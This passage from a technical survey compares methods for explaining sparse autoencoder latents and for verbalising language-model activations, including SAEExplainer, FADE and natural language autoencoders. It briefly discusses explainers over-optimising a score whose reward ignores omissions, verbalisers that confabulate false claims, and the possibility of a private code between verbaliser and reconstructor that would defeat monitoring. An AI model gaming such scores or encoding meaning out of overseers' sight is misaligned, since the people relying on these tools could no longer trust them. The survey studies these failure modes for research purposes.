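Much of this improvement barely shows up in the simulation score. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, only 9% of the sentences written from the one-pass explanations strongly activated the latent, yet those explanations had an average simulation score of 0.65. With SAGE, the share of sentences rose to 28%, but the average score rose only to 0.67. Held-out texts chosen by activation may contain few near misses such as "won't", which would explain why a simulator given the broader explanation did almost as well.

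Some of the gain in generative accuracy arises because SAGE's loop already includes the task used to measure it. The comparison also covers only ten latents per layer. More fundamentally, the test sentences are based on hypotheses, which are themselves based on the strongest activations. For example, the "days of the week" neuron that Huang and colleagues tested was also activated by a sentence about Google, but a hypothesis about days of the week would not have led GPT-5 to write such a sentence. SAGE is therefore better suited to finding cases where an explanation wrongly predicts activation than cases where it fails to predict activation.

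Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, rely less on the explainer to generate the right test. They try to refute each explanation with close negatives, which are sentences similar to those that activate the latent. Their explanations are structured as separate components, so they can describe several triggers, and a tree-based search revises them. They report that close negatives exposed biases in existing explanation methods. Like SAGE, this method improves the account of when a latent fires but does not test the latent's effects on the output.

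### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real latent, so a high score for SAGE can't show how often its explanations are correct. Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND*, a benchmark of functions on numbers and text that they built themselves. Some functions included noise or behaved differently in part of their range. A language model had to describe each function by testing it on inputs the model chose, without seeing the code.

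The model sometimes worked out a function's structure by experimenting, but more often it described the overall behaviour and missed local exceptions. The explanation "days of the week", which leaves out the preposition "on", makes the same kind of error, but researchers had to discover that exception in a real neuron, whereas the exceptions in FIND were built into the functions. Such benchmarks are limited because a function somebody wrote always has a description, while a latent may have none short enough to be useful. An explainer that does well on FIND could still invent a description for such a latent.

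### Training the explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses the test sentence as a training signal. Its explainer is a chat version of the subject model that reads no activating texts. The researchers add the latent's direction to the explainer's own activations at a placeholder word in the instructions, and first train it to reproduce Neuronpedia's explanations. For each of several thousand further latents, it then writes six candidate explanations. Another model writes four texts from each candidate $e$, and the candidate's reward is

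$$s(e) = \max_{t} a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the latent's highest activation in text $t$. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the preferred example. The rejected one is usually the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, so the explainer learns from explanations that sound plausible but activate the latent less. The researchers ran two rounds of this training.

They evaluated the result on 300 new latents in each of six layers, two from each of three subject models. The input and output scores are the firing and steering tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and guessing gives 33% on the second. Averaged over the six layers, the results were:

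| Explanations | Generative accuracy (%) | Input score (%) | Output score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default (GPT-4o mini) | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

The explainer learned from the default explanations and ended up scoring well above them. Its output score also rose, although the reward concerns only firing. One likely reason is that the explainer receives the latent's direction, which is what the latent adds to the model when it fires. The explainer's advantage on the output score is less certain than its other advantages. In a layer of Llama 3.1 8B where the researchers tested significance, its lead over GPT-5's explanations was 6 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 12). Nine tenths of the way through Gemma 2 9B, the input score was still above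 80%, but the output score was the lowest of the five depths tested.

Optimising a score can make it a worse guide to what it was meant to measure, and SAEExplainer's reward leaves room for this. Because only the best of the four texts counts, an explanation that leads to strong firing in one text out of four has a 68% chance of earning the full reward:

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)^4 \approx 0.68$$

The reward also doesn't penalise omissions. If a latent fires on a hundred words, an explanation that names only the strongest one loses nothing.

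When the researchers increased the number of candidates from two to six to ten on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, generative accuracy rose each time and the output score fell each time. They concluded that selecting for maximum activation narrows explanations, which then lose broader meaning. The evidence is weak, because they also describe the scores as relatively stable, and the output score varied by a couple of points between training runs on another layer.

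Their examples suggest a second problem. The latent for "Hates" in film titles has a recorded maximum activation of 2.97, but a text written from SAEExplainer's explanation reached 12.44. The researchers take this as confirmation that the explanation is right. It does show that the explanation contains a strong trigger, but the text uses "Hates" in three consecutive titles, which is rare in ordinary writing. All three scores in the table are based on texts that a model wrote from the explanation or produced under steering, so none of them shows how the latent fires on ordinary text. A simulation or detection score on representative text would be a useful independent check, because SAEExplainer's training didn't optimise for it.

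SAEExplainer clearly improves on one problem, that of shared labels. For 2,000 latents of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share of them were also among the 10% with the most similar explanations. This share would be 10% if directions and explanations were unrelated. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's.

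### Separating the kinds of failure

An explainer is harder to over-optimise if several scores have to agree. *FADE* (Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives each description four scores. Clarity measures whether texts written from the description activate the unit, and responsiveness measures whether natural texts that contain the concept activate it. Purity falls if the unit also fires strongly on texts without the concept. Faithfulness measures whether steering the unit brings the concept into the model's output.

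The combination of scores can narrow down why a description fails. High clarity with low purity suggests the description names only one of several triggers. If the first three scores are high and faithfulness is low, the description may be correct about when the unit fires but a poor guide to steering. FADE still can't distinguish a unit that responds to several concepts from one that responds to a single concept with no name, since both would fire on texts outside the description. It also depends on a language model to judge which texts contain the concept, so vague wording remains a problem.

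Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, remove the written explanation from the evaluation. In one test, a language model is given several texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. If it succeeds, the activating texts have something recognisable in common. A low explanation score for the same latent then suggests that the explainer or the simulator failed, which a simulation score alone can't show.

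This works better for comparing SAEs than for judging a particular explanation. A shared pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems when the texts all come from the top of the activation range. Annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study found such patterns for random directions too, so random directions might also pass this kind of test.

### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, changed what the explanation is about. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the whole activation vector at one token of one text, instead of one unit across many texts. A model called the verbaliser turns the vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs of English. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector $\hat h$. Training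 rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Both models start as copies of the subject model. The verbaliser receives $h$ where a word's vector would normally go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning on the reconstruction error then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. For a single quantity, the FVE of a best-fitting prediction is the square of its correlation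 with the true values, so an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 would correspond to simulation scores of about 0.77 to 0.89.

This removes some of the earlier difficulties. A description of several paragraphs can mention many things, so a unit's polysemanticity no longer forces a choice between them. The choice between top and random texts doesn't arise in the same form either, because the training and test activations come from a general corpus. But the objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. If a verbaliser swapped "king" and "queen" in every description, a reconstructor trained alongside it could learn the swap, and the error would stay the same. A simulator with fixed weights would read "queen" in the ordinary sense and make wrong predictions. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers penalise the verbaliser for drifting from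 the style it learned from the summaries.

The descriptions do contain false claims. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions. In *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, Anthropic considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this standard tests the wrong thing. Their example is a description saying that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstructor. The second part is a claim about what the state does. Deleting that claim, or replacing it with a false one that leads the reconstructor to a similar vector, would barely change the score.

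### Identifying an activation and describing it correctly

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the text and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. According to Šekrst and Geld, the error grew most when the deleted claim was true, less when it was false but related, and least when it was false and unrelated, though the trends were noisy. They read this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right region of the vector space, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be close. The ordering is equally compatible with a weak preference for truth. The experiment didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning or intentions, the claims people most want to verify.

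In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the distinction on one released NLA. The reconstructor turned competing descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closest to the real activation won. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent rivals that differed in one false claim about the conversation, it won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing. Denamganaï also had to treat the NLA's own description as true, although such descriptions contain errors. Rewording the descriptions with another model changed the reconstructed vectors little, so a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor doesn't explain the failure.

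Top-and-random simulation scores showed the same pattern: they could rule out unrelated explanations but often failed to rule out ones that were too broad. Šekrst and Geld connect this to the work of Bills and colleagues, whose labels could predict a neuron's activations without capturing what the neuron does.

The two methods differ in how a false claim can come to light. An explanation of a unit applies to any text, so a suitable counterexample can refute it, even if the usual scoring sets seldom contain one. An NLA's description applies to one activation, and the reconstruction test never uses it to predict anything else. On the other hand, an NLA makes interventions easy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of a moment when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and changed the references to rabbits into references to mice. They reconstructed both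 versions, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}\rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the steering succeeded about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the verbaliser has described the state's role correctly. Their objection is stronger for claims about beliefs than it is here, where the description suggested a rhyme and the edit changed the rhyme. In either case, the evidence comes from the steering, not from the FVE.

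Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the test itself in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They point out that very different descriptions can earn the same reward. For example, if an activation is a single number, one description might fit the values −1 and 1, while another fits a bell curve around 0 with a variance of 1. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average error. Their method, Flow-NLA, instead models the whole range of activations that fit a description, and rewards the verbaliser if the real activation is likely within that range. On models from three families, it kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims and writing defects.

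*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser to scores from an independent one, and judges each claim separately. It also uses artificial stories and marketplace scenes for which the researchers know exactly what each activation should contain, much as FIND did for functions.

### What a user of a public database can check

Neuronpedia often offers more than one explanation of a latent, and users have reason to read more than the default. In the *SAEExplainer* tests, sentences written from the GPT-5 and Claude explanations activated the latent about one and a half times as often as sentences written from the default ones. If two explanations disagree, a user can test the point on which they differ. Han and colleagues obtained activations through Neuronpedia's public interface, so a user who doubts an explanation can write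 a few sentences that fit it and a few that almost fit, as SAGE does, and check whether they activate the latent.

The near misses should match the claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent for a grammatical category should keep firing when the words change, while a latent for a particular word need not. To test "past tense", a user could try unfamiliar verbs in the past tense and the same verbs in the present. The user should also read examples with weaker activations, because Paulo and colleagues found "Buffy" among them for a latent that had seemed to be about buffers. Searching the database for other latents with the same label shows whether the label distinguishes this latent from others, which is the problem McCann measured. A stored score means little unless the user knows how the pipeline chose and marked the test texts, as Chen showed with explanation-free rules.

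Someone who wants to steer a latent can quickly check its explanation against the list of tokens the latent promotes. EleutherAI gets this list from vocabulary projection and uses it to sharpen explanations. If an explanation mentions business but the promoted tokens concern war, the mismatch is a reason to steer the latent and read the output before relying on the explanation. The list is less reliable for latents in early layers.

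Someone who edits a latent should change only that latent's contribution. An SAE never rebuilds the activation $h$ perfectly, so replacing $h$ with the SAE's output mixes the effect of the edit with the SAE's own error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where $D$ contains the latents' directions and $z$ and $z'$ are their activations before and after the edit. Even a clean result doesn't prove that the model normally works this way. The survey describes a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the answer through a pathway that had been inactive until the researchers intervened.

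Neuronpedia also lets visitors run NLAs on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Claims about the text are easy to check against it. For claims about what the model is doing, Šekrst and Geld suggest changing the relevant clause and running the reconstructor again. If the vector stays the same, the reconstruction score is not evidence for that clause. If the vector changes, the user can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and see whether its behaviour matches the clause.
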